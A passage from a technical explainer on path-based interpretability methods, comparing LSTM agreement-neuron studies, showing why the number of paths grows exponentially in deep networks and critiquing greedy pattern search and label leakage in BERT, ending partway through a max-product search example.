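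The two studies disagree about what the neurons do, though. Lakretz and colleagues call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit, because removing each one harmed agreement only for that number. Lu and colleagues found both neurons influential for both numbers, and suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for a neuron. Lakretz and colleagues' recordings fit this explanation. The input gate of unit 988 opens for singular subjects and stays mostly closed for plural ones, so with a plural subject the unit stores little and setting it to zero changes little. A gradient can still be large in that case, because it measures what would happen if the unit's value changed.

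They also disagree about short distances. Lakretz and colleagues found that removing either neuron did no harm when the verb came right after the subject, but removing ten other neurons did. They concluded that the network has a separate short-range mechanism that stores the number of the latest noun. Lu and colleagues reply that neurons 125 and 337 are the only important ones at short distances too. But they ranked neurons only within the primary path, which carries less than half of the positive influence in those sentences. Other neurons could carry much of the rest, so their result does not rule out a short-range mechanism.

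### How attractors interfere

To study attractors, Lu and colleagues moved the neutral baseline from the subject to the noun between the subject and the verb, and repeated the analysis. In "the boys near the tree run", they measured how the singular number of "tree" affects the lead of "run" over "runs". They found that the influence follows an equivalent path starting at this noun. The path's contribution is negative for attractors and positive for nouns with the same number as the subject. In both cases it is smaller than the contribution from the subject.

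The attractor does not reduce the primary path's share of the subject's positive influence. This share is 10% for singular subjects and 5% for plural subjects, whether "car" is singular or plural. Lu and colleagues conclude that the network makes an error because the attractor's contribution outweighs the subject's, not because it has lost the subject's number.

They also found that neurons 125 and 337 usually carry more of the attractor's negative influence than most other neurons on the path. Lakretz and colleagues, by contrast, found that the two neurons almost always supported the right verb form, even when the network as a whole predicted the wrong one. They suspected that the short-range neurons caused the errors. Both findings could be true, since an attractor can weaken the signal in the two neurons without reversing it.

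A noun with the same number as the subject also helps the network, although grammatically it should make no difference. Lu and colleagues suggest that the network has to keep track of this noun in case it is the subject of another verb. For example, "the boys near the tree" could continue with "that stands by the road", where "stands" has to agree with "tree".

### Keeping and removing the path

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the primary path is enough for agreement. They let only chosen parts of the network respond to the sentence and fixed all other gates and candidates at their averages over the test sentences. They used averages rather than zeros because a gate set to zero blocks every signal it controls. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

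| Parts that respond to the sentence | "near the car" | "near the car kindly" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's primary path | 70% | 69% |
| All except the subject's primary path | 51% | 55% |
| All except the intervening noun's primary path | 93% | 99% |

The full model scored lower on the first template than in the tests by Lakretz and colleagues, where it averaged 94% accuracy, so the percentages here are best compared with each other.

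Keeping only the subject's path is a precise test because the primary path is the only route left when all the gates are fixed and only the candidates at the subject can change. This path raises accuracy from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to about 70%. That gain is roughly half of the full model's advantage over guessing on the first template and two fifths on the second. Lu and colleagues conclude that the primary paths account for most of the network's ability to track subject number, but these figures suggest that one path alone accounts for about half.

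Removing the path is a less precise test because it fixes the subject's candidates in both layers, which blocks many other paths too. On the first template, 2,152 of the 6,946 paths pass through at least one of the two candidates, so the drop to 51% shows the effect of blocking almost a third of the paths, including the strongest. The network still tended to match the verb to the nearer noun rather than guess at random. With singular subjects, it was right 77% of the time when the other noun was also singular and 36% of the time when it was plural.

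Fixing the candidates at the intervening noun gave the clearest result. On the first template, accuracy rose from 74% to 94% for singular subjects with a plural attractor, and from 80% to 92% for plural subjects with a singular one. When both nouns were plural, it fell from 97% to 91%, because the network could no longer use the second noun as a cue. These changes confirm that much of the interference enters through those candidates, as the path scores had indicated.

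### Rule or heuristic

Lu and colleagues conclude that the network has generalised knowledge of agreement. Their reasons are that the same path is strongest in every sentence type and that attractors do not reduce its share. They describe the contribution of the other paths as insignificant compared with that of the primary path. This may be true of each one separately, but in the sentences with words between subject and verb, the other paths together have 90% to 97% of the positive influence, and the primary path has 3% to 10%.

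The primary path's share also falls as sentences get longer. Lu and colleagues expected this to continue, and speculated that in long enough contexts no path would stand out and the network would rely mostly on heuristics. Listing every path to test this soon becomes impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with context length. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) therefore uses a greedy search instead of listing them all.

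The subject is the first noun in all of these sentences, so even a much larger share would not settle the question. A network that stored the number of the first noun and used it at the verb could produce the same path and two neurons. Ruling out this heuristic requires sentences in which the first noun is not the subject of the verb being tested.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested such sentences on an Italian LSTM with a similar number neuron. One example, in translation, is "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows". The first-noun heuristic cannot explain the neuron's behavior on this sentence. The neuron stored the number of "son", returned to about zero after "says", and then stored the number of "friend".

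The network failed when one subject and its verb were nested between another subject and its verb, as in "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". The neuron stored the number of "son" for the outer verb, "avoids", but the network could not reliably store the number of "girl" as well. When the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb, "loves". Italian students also made more errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance.

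A later experiment points to the same limit. Lakretz (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained six kinds of recurrent network, the family that includes LSTMs, on an artificial language. All six handled longer distances between subject and verb than those in their training data, but none reliably handled deeper nesting.

Lakretz and colleagues found that the English network also contains a neuron that tracks sentence structure, unit 1150, which stays active from the subject to its verb, even across another noun and verb. Its connections push the forget gates of the two number neurons towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number. A ranking of paths by how much number information they carry could easily miss this neuron, because it affects the labels on the primary path's edges without being on the path itself. Unit 1150 is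 better evidence of grammatical knowledge than the primary path's share is. The network seems to have learned a structural procedure that works for one long-distance subject at a time, alongside simpler cues such as the number of the nearest noun.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar concentration in Pythia-1b, a transformer language model with 16 layers. It traced most of the model's agreement signal to ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, and eight neurons at that position. Fixing these parts at their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. The full model failed on about 5% of the test pairs, and its errors came in sentences with attractors. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*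 (2025), language models' trouble with attractors may mean that they rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule.

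## Why the number of paths grows exponentially

Lu and colleagues scored the LSTM's paths one by one, but most networks have far too many paths for this. A path can follow any of several edges at each layer, so the number of paths is the number of options at each layer multiplied together.

### Counting the choices

In a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. A path from one input to one output passes through one neuron in each hidden layer. If there are *L* hidden layers with *w* neurons each, the path makes *L* choices with *w* options each, so the number of paths is

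$$w\times w\times\cdots\times w=w^L$$

Each additional layer of *w* neurons multiplies the number of paths by *w* but adds only *w*² edges. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons. About 281,000 edges lead from its inputs to any one output, but they form 784 × 128¹² paths, or about 1.5 × 10²⁸. Many of these paths have a value of zero because they pass through a silent neuron. But even if half the neurons in every hidden layer are silent, about 3.7 × 10²⁴ paths remain.

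Skip connections create choices even when each block of the network is a single node, because a path can go through the block or around it. If the signal is a single number and the block computes *f*, the derivative is 1 + *f*′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. Three blocks in a row give

$$(1+f_1')(1+f_2')(1+f_3')=1+f_1'+f_2'+f_3'+f_1'f_2'+f_1'f_3'+f_2'f_3'+f_1'f_2'f_3'$$

Each of the eight terms is one route. A fourth block would double the number, and *L* blocks give 2ᴸ routes.

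In a transformer, a path can also move between tokens. BERT, for example, fills in a masked word using the words on both sides of it. Suppose each node is a token's whole vector after one layer. If we trace a path back from the masked word, it can come from any of the *N* tokens at each of the *L* layers, so there are *N*ᴸ paths. With ten tokens and six layers, there are a million paths.

If the attention heads and skip connections are nodes too, the path at each layer can come from any of the *N* tokens through any of the *A* heads, or from the same token through the skip connection, which makes *AN* + 1 options per layer. With ten tokens, eight heads and six layers, the total is 81⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹. These results match *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, which puts the two counts at 10⁶ and 10¹¹ or more for sentences that average over ten words. For a larger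 BERT with 12 layers and 12 heads, the same formulas give 10¹² and about 10²⁵ paths for ten tokens.

Most current language models process text only from left to right, so a path cannot move back to an earlier token. In the six-layer example, this leaves 5,005 of the million token-level paths. But with eight heads in each layer, more than a billion paths remain if those through different heads are counted separately.

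In a recurrent network, the exponent grows with the length of the text. The network uses the same neurons for every word, but the computation graph contains a new copy of them for each word, so even a shallow network has a deep graph when the text is long. For example, a simple recurrent network might have one layer of 650 neurons, each feeding all 650 at the next word. After ten words, about 10²⁸ paths lead from one input number at the first word to one output. The number of paths in the LSTM's gate-level graph grew more slowly, but one additional word still multiplied it by about six.

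### Path lengths in residual networks

Some of these paths are stronger than others. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied which paths carry the gradient in residual networks, which have a skip connection around every block. Their main example was an image classifier with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, which gives it 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

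The length of a route is the number of blocks it goes through. The number of routes of length *k* is the number of ways to choose *k* blocks out of 54, so the lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on 27. More than 95% of the routes go through 19 to 35 blocks.

To measure the gradient on routes of a given length, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole network. In the backward pass, they let the gradient through *k* randomly chosen blocks and sent it around the rest, so that it followed a single route. They did this 1,000 times for each length. The size of the gradient that reached the input fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it had passed through.

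They then multiplied the typical gradient at each length by the number of routes of that length. Almost all of the total gradient came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all routes.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every block passes on a quarter of the gradient. Routes of length *k* then carry a total of

$$\binom{54}{k}\left(\frac14\right)^k$$

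The combined contribution of all paths of a given length is largest at 10 and 11 blocks, and lengths from 5 to 17 account for 97% of the total. Paths through 27 blocks are the most numerous, but each is so weak that together they contribute almost nothing.

Adding up the sizes of gradients ignores cancellation, so this measurement shows how strong the routes are, not how much they contribute to the final gradient. Veit and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by training a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch, so that a typical route went through 11 or 12 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the network trained in the usual way, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training therefore did not need routes through more than 23 blocks.

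Removing one block from the residual network destroys half of its routes, but for most blocks this made no noticeable difference. In VGG, a classifier without skip connections, removing any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing ten blocks from the residual network left only one route in 1,024, and the error rate rose to about 20%. Long routes are more likely to be lost than short ones. About a third of the five-block routes survive the removal of ten blocks, but only about one in 2,800 of the 27-block routes do. Veit and colleagues conclude that the routes behave like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are combined.

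Later work supports part of this account. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) placed several blocks side by side instead of one after another, while keeping the number of weights the same. A 14-layer version had an error rate of 6.42%, almost as low as the 6.37% of a 110-layer residual network. An eight-layer version had an error rate of 7.37%, so some depth was still useful. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble is dynamic, and that this makes very deep networks easy to train while keeping the advantage of depth.

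Even so, there are too many short routes to list. In the 54-block network, they make up 0.45% of all routes, which is still about 80 trillion.

### From paths to running time

Graph neural networks have both path counts and measured times. Their input is itself a graph, such as a molecule or a network of contacts between people, and each layer updates every node's vector using its neighbours' vectors. A route through the network, called a walk, is a sequence of nodes from the input graph, with one at the start and one after each layer. A graph with *M* nodes and a network with *L* layers therefore give *M*ᴸ⁺¹ possible sequences.

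Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, timed the scoring of all walks. Their scores multiply shares of the output instead of derivatives, but this does not change the number of walks. The running times follow from the counts:

1. One set of test graphs had 25 nodes, and the network had three layers. This gives 25⁴ = 390,625 walks. Scoring them took 15.9 seconds, or about 24,600 walks per second.
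2. In the same network, a node's vector has 1 number at the input, 20 after each of the first two layers and 2 after the last. Each walk therefore contains 1 × 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 neuron-level walks, for a total of 312.5 million. At the same speed, scoring them would take about 3.5 hours, and Xiong and colleagues report that it took over 3 hours.
3. A simulated epidemic had 1,000 people, and the network had four layers. This gives 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ walks, which would take about 1,300 years at the same speed.

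Xiong and colleagues estimate that the last case would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years, presumably because each walk takes longer to score in the larger network. Their approximate search for the strongest walk took 0.137 seconds.

The estimate seems to include walks that step between people who had no contact with each other, and these always score zero. The epidemic graphs have about 4,000 links among 1,000 people, so at each step a walk can follow one of about four links or stay at the same person. If the links were spread evenly, there would be only about 1,000 × 5⁴ = 625,000 walks to score. A program that skipped the missing links could therefore list them all, although each further layer would multiply the number by five. Skipping missing links would not reduce the number of walks in a fully connected network, because it has none.

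### Summing, maximising and listing

A network can have too many paths to list and still allow fast answers to some questions about them. It is easy to confuse three tasks, shown here for the small network whose four paths are worth 4, 2, 6 and −5:

| Task | Answer | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all paths | 7 | Proportional to the number of edges |
| Find the strongest path | *s*, *b*, *c*, *t*, worth 6 | Often proportional to the number of edges |
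| List all paths | 4, 2, 6, −5 | At least proportional to the number of paths |

Backpropagation does the first task by reusing partial sums. The same method can count the paths. If every edge is labeled 1, each path has a value of 1, so the sum is the number of paths.

Finding the strongest path can be just as fast, because a program can keep the best product at each node instead of the sum. Du and colleagues show that this takes time linear in the number of edges. The method works when a path's score is a single product, as it is for one input. When the score is an average over many inputs, the search becomes harder because the best path on each input may differ from the best path on average.

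No method can list all the paths quickly, because the list is exponentially long. A computer listing a billion paths per second would need about 480 billion years for the 12-layer digit classifier. A backward sweep can add up the paths using each of the 281,000 edges only once.

The search used on BERT is greedy and takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows like a fixed power of the network's size. It can miss the strongest path. Du and colleagues write that this search runs in exponential time, but that is true only of listing every path.

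### What coarser nodes save and hide

Grouping neurons into larger nodes shrinks the base of the exponential. In the 25-node graphs, it reduced the number of walks by a factor of 800 and the running time from hours to seconds. Liu and colleagues also analysed a model of the mouse retina with two hidden layers, each divided into 16 channels representing cell types. With channels as nodes, only 16 × 16 = 256 paths lead to each output cell, few enough to examine every one. The number of paths still grows exponentially, however, as long as paths can go through more than one node in each layer.

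This saving hides some of the cancellation between positive and negative contributions. Liu and colleagues measured cancellation at different levels of detail in their digit classifier with three hidden layers. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, they added up the sizes of all positive and negative contributions and divided the result by the size of the net contribution. A ratio of 1 means no cancellation. The ratio was typically about three times as high when they split a neuron's contribution into its 16,384 paths as when they split it into its 128 outgoing edges. They found the same pattern in three networks trained from different random starting points.

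One of these neurons was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. The path scores showed that strong positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled each other.

The strongest coarse path also may not contain the strongest fine path. Xiong and colleagues point out that many weak neuron-level walks can add up to a strong node-level walk. For example, a coarse path made up of ten fine paths that each score 1 has a total score of 10. It outranks a coarse path that contains only one fine path with a score of 5, even though that fine path is the strongest. An analyst who ranks the coarse paths first and examines only the top one in detail would miss the strongest fine path.

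A more detailed explanation can be longer even when it uses a smaller percentage of the available components. In the three-layer digit classifier, Liu and colleagues could account for half of the change in the output with about 10% of the neurons in a layer (about 13), 1% of the edges between layers (about 160 between two hidden layers), or less than 0.1% of the paths (fewer than 1.6 million of the 1.6 billion paths to each output).

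## Greedy search through sets of paths in BERT

A ten-token sentence has about 2.8 × 10¹¹ paths through the attention heads and skip connections of a six-layer BERT, too many to rank one by one as Lu and colleagues did in the LSTM. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Kaiji Lu, Zifan Wang and two co-authors therefore score large sets of paths together. Their search starts with all the paths from a word to the output and shrinks this set layer by layer until one path is left. They posted a first version in November 2020 as *Abstracting Influence Paths for Explaining (Contextualization of) BERT Models* and presented the final version at NeurIPS in 2021.

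### Patterns

A pattern is an ordered list of nodes that stands for every path passing through those nodes in that order. The shortest pattern lists only the source and the target, so it stands for every path between them. A pattern with a node in every layer stands for a single path.

The influence of a pattern is the sum of the influences of its paths. Computing it does not require listing them, because every path in the pattern consists of one segment from each listed node to the next, and any choice of segments makes a valid path. The sum therefore factorises. For a pattern with nodes π₁ to πₙ and a single input,

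$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\pi}\ \prod_{(u\to v)\,\in\,p}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}=\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(\ \sum_{q\,\in\,P(\pi_i,\pi_{i+1})}\ \prod_{(u\to v)\,\in\,q}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\right)=\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{d\pi_{i+1}}{d\pi_i}$$

The sum in brackets runs over all segments between two neighbouring nodes in the list. By the chain rule, it equals the derivative of the later node with respect to the earlier one, which backpropagation computes. A pattern with four nodes therefore needs three derivatives, however many paths it represents. As with single paths, the average over the distribution of interest is taken after the derivatives are multiplied.

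The small network from the first section, with its four paths worth 4, 2, 6 and −5, has these patterns among others:

| Pattern | Product of derivatives | Paths it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, *t* | 7 | 4 + 2 + 6 − 5 |
| *s*, *a*, *t* | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 |
| *s*, *b*, *t* | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 − 5 |
| *s*, *c*, *t* | 5 × 2 = 10 | 4 + 6 |
| *s*, *d*, *t* | −3 × 1 = −3 | 2 − 5 |
| *s*, *b*, *c*, *t* | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |

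Inserting *a* or *b* splits the total of 7 into 6 and 1, and inserting *c* or *d* splits it into 10 and −3. Both pairs sum to 7, as hierarchical completeness requires.

In BERT, a node can be a token's whole vector, so each derivative in the product is a matrix. A program can get the same result without building these matrices by running a backward pass that sets the other nodes in each listed layer to zero.

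### Guided pattern refinement

The search, which Lu, Wang and colleagues call guided pattern refinement, uses the pattern scores to decide where to look. For one word of the sentence, it works as follows:

1. Start with the pattern that contains only the word and the quantity of interest.
2. Insert each token's vector after the first layer in turn, compute the influence of each resulting pattern, and keep the token that gives the highest.
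3. Do the same for each later layer, leaving the earlier choices as they are. The pattern now specifies one token per layer.
4. For each step from one layer to the next, try every attention head that could carry the signal between the two chosen tokens. If the token stays the same, try the skip connection as well. Keep the option with the highest influence.

The search is fast because it is greedy, taking the best option at each step and never revisiting the choice. In the six-layer BERT with eight heads per layer, the last layer's token is fixed because the model makes its prediction at the masked word. For each word in a ten-token sentence, the search therefore computes 5 × 10 = 50 scores to choose the tokens and at most 6 × 9 = 54 to choose the heads and skip connections. That makes at most 1,040 pattern scores for all ten words, compared with 2.8 × 10¹¹ paths.

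The search needs about (*L* − 1)*N* + *L*(*A* + 1) scores per word in a model with *L* layers, *A* heads per layer and *N* tokens. Each additional layer adds to this number but multiplies the number of paths. With 12 layers and 12 heads, the search needs at most 266 scores per word, and there are about 10²⁵ paths in total.

Lu, Wang and colleagues report that the search takes about half a minute per sentence on one GPU of the time, and about a minute per sentence in a sentiment task. If it computes 1,040 scores in half a minute, it computes about 35 per second. Scoring all the paths separately at that speed would take roughly 260 years.

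The search first chooses tokens based on the combined influence of all the heads between them, then compares the individual heads. It can therefore miss a strong head between two tokens if the other heads between them have influence in the opposite direction.

### What the search found

Lu, Wang and colleagues applied the search to two BERT models and seven subtasks. Four of the subtasks test subject-verb agreement with different material around the subject and verb. Two require a reflexive pronoun, such as "himself" or "themselves", that matches an earlier noun. The last is sentiment classification, which means labelling a text as positive or negative.

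Each layer contributes either a head or a skip connection to a pattern, and 75.4% of these nodes were skip connections. Picking at random among the 81 options per layer in a ten-token sentence would have given about 1%. Lu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the information in BERT flows through skip connections instead of attention heads.

The percentage counts steps, not amounts of information. A skip connection keeps a signal at the same token, so information about any other word can reach the masked word only through at least one head. In the six-layer model, at most five of the six nodes in such a pattern can therefore be skip connections, or 83%. The share of 75.4% is close to that limit, which suggests that a typical pattern uses a head in only one or two layers and skip connections in the rest. Veit and colleagues measured something similar in residual networks,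 where most of the gradient bypassed most of the blocks.

Two further measures describe how compact the patterns are. Concentration is the fraction of the words' influence that the patterns carry, and path share is the fraction of all paths that they contain. Once the search has chosen a token and a head or skip connection in every layer, each pattern is a single path in the graph of heads and skip connections. Ten words give ten paths out of 2.8 × 10¹¹, a path share of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The concentration is far higher than the path share.

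A path can have a high concentration even when the remaining paths are strong, because backpropagation gives only the net influence of a word, after positive and negative paths have offset each other. In the small network, the best path contributes 6 to a net total of 7, so its concentration is 86%. Among the paths through *b* alone, the net total is only 1, so the same path would have a concentration of 600%. The shares in the LSTM study avoided this problem because Lu and colleagues could add up all the positive paths separately.

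Some patterns also varied more from sentence to sentence than others did. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that the consistency of the patterns indicates how well BERT performs. This fits the LSTM result, in which the same path was strongest in every sentence type and the network was usually right. However, this is a correlation, and easy sentences could produce both consistent patterns and high accuracy.

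To test whether the patterns are enough for the task, Lu, Wang and colleagues removed all the model's nodes outside them and measured accuracy. They compared the result with those for random patterns, patterns chosen by attention weights, and patterns chosen by two layer-based measures, internal influence and conductance (which also takes into account how much a node's value changes). The refined patterns accounted for far more of the model's performance than the attention-based and layer-based ones.

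Attention weights show how much information one token draws from another, but not whether that information affects the output. Internal influence and conductance measure an effect on the output, but they score each node separately, so the highest-scoring nodes in two neighbouring layers may be only weakly connected.

Suppose the edge from *a* to *c* in the small network had the label 0 instead of 1. The nodes with the highest conductance would be *a* in the first layer, with 2, and *c* in the second, with 6, but the path through both would be worth 0. Guided pattern refinement would also begin with *a*, but it would then score *c* only by the paths through *a* and choose *d*, which gives a path worth 2. It would miss the path through *b* and *c*, which would still be worth 6.

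### A reduced model that beats the full one

On the two reflexive-pronoun subtasks, the reduced model was more accurate than BERT itself, scoring 98% against BERT's 83% on one and 99% against 73% on the other. An explanation of BERT should presumably account for its errors too. On the second subtask, BERT is wrong on 27% of sentences and the reduced model on only 1%, so the reduced model leaves out nearly all of those errors.

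The likely cause is that the test keeps only the patterns of words that help the correct answer. Suppose the noun that the pronoun refers to adds 3 to the correct pronoun's lead, while another noun subtracts 4. The full model's lead is −1, so it chooses the wrong pronoun. Keeping only the helpful noun's pattern makes the lead 3, and the answer is right. If contributions added up, this would give the right answer in every sentence with at least one helpful word, whatever the full model answered. In a real network, removing nodes also changes the gradients of the remaining ones, so perfect accuracy is not guaranteed, but 98% and 99% are close to it.

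Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this problem label leakage. They study methods that select the most important parts of an input, and prove that if the selection uses the correct answer, the selected parts can predict that answer better than the whole input does. This happens because such methods give low scores to evidence for other answers and so leave it out. In their example, a hospital note says "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but leaving out "denies" could make it look like 80%.

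The quantity of interest in the BERT study has the same weakness. It is the score of the correct form minus that of the wrong one, so the search uses information about which answer is correct. One could remove this leak by keeping the words that favour whichever form BERT scores higher. A faithful reduced model would then repeat BERT's mistakes, and its accuracy should fall to about 83% and 73%. Jethani and colleagues warn that this kind of selection can still make the model look more confident than it is.

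The leak has less effect on the comparison with other ways of choosing patterns. If every method keeps patterns for the same helpful words, they all benefit from the leak, and the differences in accuracy come from the routes they chose. The method's advantage over attention-based patterns is therefore better evidence for it than its high accuracy.

Whether beating the full model counts as success also depends on the aim. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task, separate two aims that earlier tests had often mixed. They start from the ratio

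$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* measures performance, *C* is the part that the analyst keeps, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A higher *f* is better if the aim is to find components that help with the task, but if the aim is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes, the best value is 1, and values above 1 are as much of a mismatch as values below it. Mueller and colleagues compute both measures over a range of sizes for *C*, so that the result doesn't depend on one conveniently chosen size.

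They define *m* as a difference between two answers' scores, but accuracy gives a rough idea of what the formula would mean for BERT. If we take 50% as the accuracy of guessing, the reflexive-pronoun results give

$$\frac{0.98-0.50}{0.83-0.50}\approx1.45\qquad\qquad\frac{0.99-0.50}{0.73-0.50}\approx2.13$$

Both results are excellent if the aim is to help with the task. But a reduced model that matched the full model would have *f* = 1, and the one with 99% accuracy is 1.13 away from that. A model that guessed would have *f* = 0 and be only 1 away, so it would count as the closer match.

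Small overshoots are common in tests of this kind. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that circuits of 20 neurons averaged 1.01 on a similar measure over 16 prompts, and suggests that the neurons outside a circuit can, on balance, suppress the answer. On every prompt, the full model gave the target word a probability of at least about 80%, so removing the suppression could not improve the score by much. There was much more room for improvement in BERT, because it made errors on reflexive pronouns.

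### How the greedy choice goes wrong

A pattern's influence is a net total, so the search can discard a strong path because of the other paths that share its node. This already happens in the small network, with its original labels:

| Step | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *s*, *t*: 7 | |
| First hidden layer | through *a*: 6, through *b*: 1 | *a* |
| Second hidden layer | through *a* and *c*: 4, through *a* and *d*: 2 | *c* |

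The search returns the path through *a* and *c*, worth 4. It misses the path through *b* and *c*, worth 6, because it scores the two paths through *b* only by their sum, which is 1 because the other path is worth −5.

The result also depends on the order in which the search visits the layers. If it began with the second hidden layer, it would choose *c* (10) over *d* (−3), then compare *a* and *b* among the paths through *c* and correctly choose *b*. But working backwards is no safer in general, because reversing all the edges of the small network produces one in which the backward search fails and the forward search succeeds.

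Even without cancellation, the search can end up with a weak path, because many weak paths through one node can add up to more than a single strong path through another.

When all the tokens are available at each layer, the greedy search is guaranteed to choose a token-level path with at least the average influence of all such paths from the source. This is because, at every layer, if a total of *S* is split among *N* options, the largest share is at least *S*/*N*. In the small network, the average is 7/4 = 1.75, and the search found a path with an influence of 4. But when most paths have almost no influence, the average is low and the guarantee is weak.

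A common remedy is beam search, which keeps several of the best partial patterns at each layer instead of one. Keeping two would be enough in the small network, because the first step would keep both *a* and *b*. A larger network can contain more misleading nodes than the beam can hold, so a wider beam reduces the risk of missing the best pattern but doesn't remove it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) found the same weakness in the related problem of describing what a neuron detects, where beam search sometimes missed the best description because it could not revise earlier decisions.

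It is unknown how often such errors occur in BERT, but transformers contain the cancellation that causes them. In an image transformer, Liu and colleagues grouped paths by whether they went through a head or the skip connection in each of two chosen blocks. For some pairs of blocks, the paths that went through a head in both had positive and negative contributions of similar size, so their total was small. A greedy search would tend to choose skip connections over these paths, so part of the 75.4% in BERT could come from the search method.

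Some later work still uses greedy search. The method in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the influence score with a new one, but it still picks one neuron per layer and keeps it.

### How close the patterns are to the best

Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over inputs rules out an exact search with a guaranteed running time, so they compared the patterns from their greedy search with random ones. They drew 1,000 random patterns for each of 100 words and found that the search did better.

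Part of this result follows from the method, because the average random pattern scores about as high as the average path, and the greedy search is guaranteed to score at least as high as the average path at the token level. The comparison is informative only if the search also beats the best random pattern, and even then it leaves many possible paths untested.

If 0.3% of all patterns were stronger than the one found, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So when a pattern beats all 1,000 random ones, we can be confident only that it is in the top 0.3%. In a ten-token sentence, one word has 100,000 token-level paths in the six-layer model, so about 300 of them could be stronger. If we count heads and skip connections separately, the word has about 28 billion paths, and 85 million could be stronger.

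Random patterns are also a weak baseline. The patterns that the search found consist mostly of skip connections, but among routes drawn uniformly from all those through heads and skip connections, only about one in three million has four or more skip connections in six layers. A sample of 1,000 would almost never contain a pattern like those the search found. A more demanding test would change one or two nodes of the winning pattern at a time and check whether any resulting pattern scores higher. In the small network, changing *a* to *b* in the greedy path would give the better path.

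Liu and colleagues had a stronger standard of comparison because they could compute the true strongest paths in a digit classifier with three hidden layers and over a billion paths. To find a given number of the strongest paths, a layer-by-layer beam search had to list about 100 times that many when it ranked the edges between layers, and about 10,000 times that many when it ranked the neurons in each layer.

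Cancellation would lead us to expect this difference between the two rankings. A neuron's score adds up all the paths through it, while an edge's score adds up only the paths that use that connection, so fewer paths can offset each other or make a weak path look strong. Even the neuron ranking took much less computation than listing every path, since 10 million is less than 1% of the paths in this network.

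Liu and colleagues apply the figure of 10,000 to guided pattern refinement, the BERT method, which they describe as a beam search heuristic. But they did not run this method in their test. It scores each new node together with the nodes it has already chosen, so it uses more information than a ranking of separate neurons or edges. Its nodes in BERT are also whole token vectors and heads, not single neurons, and it returns one pattern per word instead of a long list. We therefore can't use the factors of 100 and 10,000 to estimate how often it misses the strongest path in BERT. The test does show that, in a small trained network, the nodes and edges with the largest totals can be a poor guide to the strongest paths.

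## Finding the strongest path exactly

In the small network, the greedy search returns a path with a value of 4, although the strongest path has a value of 6. A small change to backpropagation finds the strongest path directly. Du and colleagues described this change in 2023 and applied it to BERT. The modified method handles one input at a time, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of edges, as it does for an ordinary gradient.

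The earlier 2020 study of the LSTM listed every path, which is exact but slow. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2021) used a greedy search, which is faster but can miss the strongest path. An appendix to that paper already noted that dynamic programming would work for plain gradients, though not for the averaged gradients it used.

### Replacing addition with the maximum

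Backpropagation saves work because multiplication distributes over addition, so a factor shared by several paths can move outside a bracket. Multiplication by a number that isn't negative also distributes over the maximum. For the two paths through *a* in the small network,

$$\max(2\cdot 1\cdot 2,\ 2\cdot 1\cdot 1)=2\cdot\max(1\cdot 2,\ 1\cdot 1)=4$$

A program can therefore choose the stronger route from *a* to the output before examining anything earlier in the path. The earlier part multiplies both routes by the same factor, so the weaker route can never become the stronger one, and the program can discard it.

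Max-product search applies this at every node. It works backwards from the output like backpropagation, but at each node it keeps the largest product instead of the sum. It also stores a pointer to the next node on the path that gives that product.

| Node | Options | Value kept | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | | 1 | |
| *c* | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 | *t* |
| *d* | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | *t* |
| *a* | through *c*: 1 × 2 = 2, through *d*: 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | *c* |
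| *b* | through *c*: 3 × 2 = 6, through *d*: −5 × 1 = −5 | 6 | *c* |
| *s* | through *a*: 2 × 2 = 4, through *b*: 1 × 6 = 6 | 6 | *b* |

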